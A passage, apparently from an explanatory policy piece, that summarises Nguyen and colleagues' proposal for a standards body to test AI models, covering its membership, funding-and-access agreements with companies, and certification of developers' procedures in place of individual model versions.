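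Other governments might not accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. The public might not accept it either if it tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored privacy, jobs and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and funding for work on rights and privacy. This could make the body more widely trusted, but its members would have more to disagree about and only 30 days to review each model.

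The body would also depend on access that companies could withdraw. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues would tie money and access together in multi-year agreements that also cover models companies use only internally. A company unhappy with a result then couldn't cut off either the money or the access while appearing to honour the other.

Compulsory testing would require a clear pass mark, which evaluation research can't yet provide. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuing checks instead of a particular version of a model. That avoids approving a model that changes a month later, but a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Nguyen and colleagues also want the standards body to say plainly that its early evaluations are provisional.
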